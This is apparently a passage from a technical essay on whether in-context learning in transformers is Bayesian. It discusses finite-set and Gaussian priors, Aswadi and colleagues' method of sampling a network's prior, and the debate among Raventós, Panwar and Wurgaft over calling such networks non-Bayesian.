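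Blurred memory would also make s fall on new tasks, but more gradually. In the one-dimensional example with ε² = 0.25, s would be 0.42 after one example and 0.09 after four, compared with 0.27 and 0.004 under the mixed prior. In higher dimensions, the part of h that lies off the line between F and G would help distinguish the two cases. On long prompts from training tasks, F and G nearly coincide and s becomes unreliable, so the early positions matter most there.

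Nobody appears to have published this comparison for networks whose predictions fall between those of the two predictors. Panwar and colleagues came closest. They plotted the squared distance from the implied vector to each predictor's estimate for networks trained on 8, 32, 256 and 65,536 tasks, at every prompt length and at several points in training. But they did this only for new tasks, and they averaged the distances over many prompts, so the plots don't show how the weight changes along a single prompt.

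### Sampling a network's prior

Aswadi and colleagues take a more direct approach. They let a network generate its own data, then work out which task the data imply, without starting from a list of candidate predictors.

Their simplest case is a transformer trained on sequences of coin tosses, where each sequence comes from a coin with its own bias and all biases are equally likely. Given an empty prompt, the network outputs a probability of heads for the first toss. The experimenter draws a toss with that probability, adds it to the prompt, and repeats this many times. The share of heads in the finished sequence is one sample from the network's prior over biases. Starting from real tosses instead gives a sample from its posterior. In this case, both sets of samples closely matched the exact distributions, including the posterior after 5 heads in 32 tosses.

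For regression, the experimenter supplies random inputs, the network generates the targets, and ordinary least squares recovers the task. The network must output a probability distribution over targets, not just a mean, so Aswadi and colleagues trained new networks that do. With eight training tasks, the tasks sampled from an empty prompt clustered around the training tasks, as expected under the finite-set prior. After eight examples from a training task, the samples matched the finite-set posterior.

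After eight examples from a new task, the samples matched neither the finite-set posterior nor the Gaussian one. So even a network trained on very few tasks, whose prior looks like the finite set, may not apply that prior to every prompt. Another possible explanation is that the method assumes the network treats its generated examples as interchangeable, at least in the long run, and a trained network may not do so. Aswadi and colleagues say they don't know which explanation is right. In the urn and Markov-chain problems, the corresponding samples resembled the finite-set posterior, though less clearly for Markov chains.

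With more tasks, the posterior samples moved from the finite-set posterior to the Gaussian one, and with 32 tasks they showed transient generalization during training. The prior samples are less informative when M is large, because the finite-set prior then looks much like the Gaussian. This limits their use above the task-diversity threshold, where we would most like to know whether the network retains any trace of the individual tasks.

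Evidence from inside networks is also limited to those that clearly match one predictor. The linear decoders in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* suggest that a memorising network represents a posterior over its stored Markov chains, but this result doesn't extend to networks between the two predictors.

### What "non-Bayesian" means

Raventós and colleagues put "non-Bayesian" in the title of their paper, but in the text they specify that networks trained on many tasks are non-Bayesian "with respect to the pretraining task distribution". They accept that ridge regression is Bayesian for a Gaussian prior and use that fact to define their benchmark.

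Panwar and colleagues are more cautious and write of "apparent deviation from Bayesian inference". Small transformers deviate in a different way, by acting like gradient descent, and the paper suggests that this may be the best approximation to Bayesian inference possible with limited capacity.

Wurgaft and colleagues object to the label. They argue that it is more useful to ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian, since a learner that prefers simple predictors can reasonably choose ridge regression despite its higher training loss. They conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian if the learner is assumed to prefer simplicity and to learn slowly from data, with the early levelling-off described above as an exception.

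Much of this disagreement is about what "prior" means. Raventós and colleagues mean a prior over tasks that equals the training distribution, while Wurgaft and colleagues mean a prior over predictors. A network can depart from the first and still follow the second. The first usage is narrower than the one in ordinary statistics, where a prior doesn't have to match the frequencies in any data set. It is still important here because the finite-set prior is the one whose posterior mean minimises the training loss, so a network that departs from it has missed its training optimum.

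Other parts of the dispute are empirical. Experiments can show which predictor a network resembles, how that changes with training, and whether any single prior over tasks reproduces the network's answers across prompts. They can also show whether a measure of simplicity, fixed in advance, predicts when the network will switch from one predictor to the other.

A risk of the broader usage is that a free choice of prior can accommodate almost anything. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, a classical result in decision theory, makes this precise. Roughly, if no other predictor does at least as well on every task and better on some, then under mild conditions the predictor is Bayes-optimal for some prior or is a limit of such Bayes-optimal predictors. Calling a network Bayesian for an unspecified prior therefore means little more than that no other predictor improves on it in this way. If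 every prior over tasks fails, one can still add a prior at a higher level, as Wurgaft and colleagues do with their fixed average.

Calling such a model Bayesian is informative only if its prior is determined independently of the answers it is meant to explain. Blurred memory came close to meeting this condition because it had only one adjustable number, but it failed above 2¹³ tasks. The preference for simple predictors meets the condition only in part, because Wurgaft and colleagues fitted its strength to the networks' behaviour. Their formula's accuracy supports the trade-off between loss and complexity, but it doesn't show that the trade-off is Bayesian, because any learner that weighed the two in the same proportions would fit the formula equally well.

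The same problem arises for the networks that solved tasks outside the part of the sphere they were trained on. One could attribute a wider prior to them, but only after seeing how far they extrapolate. Sampling avoids this circularity because it can estimate a network's prior from an empty prompt, and Bayes' rule then predicts the network's answers to every other prompt. In the regression network with eight tasks, that prediction was right for the prompt from a training task but wrong for the prompt from a new one.
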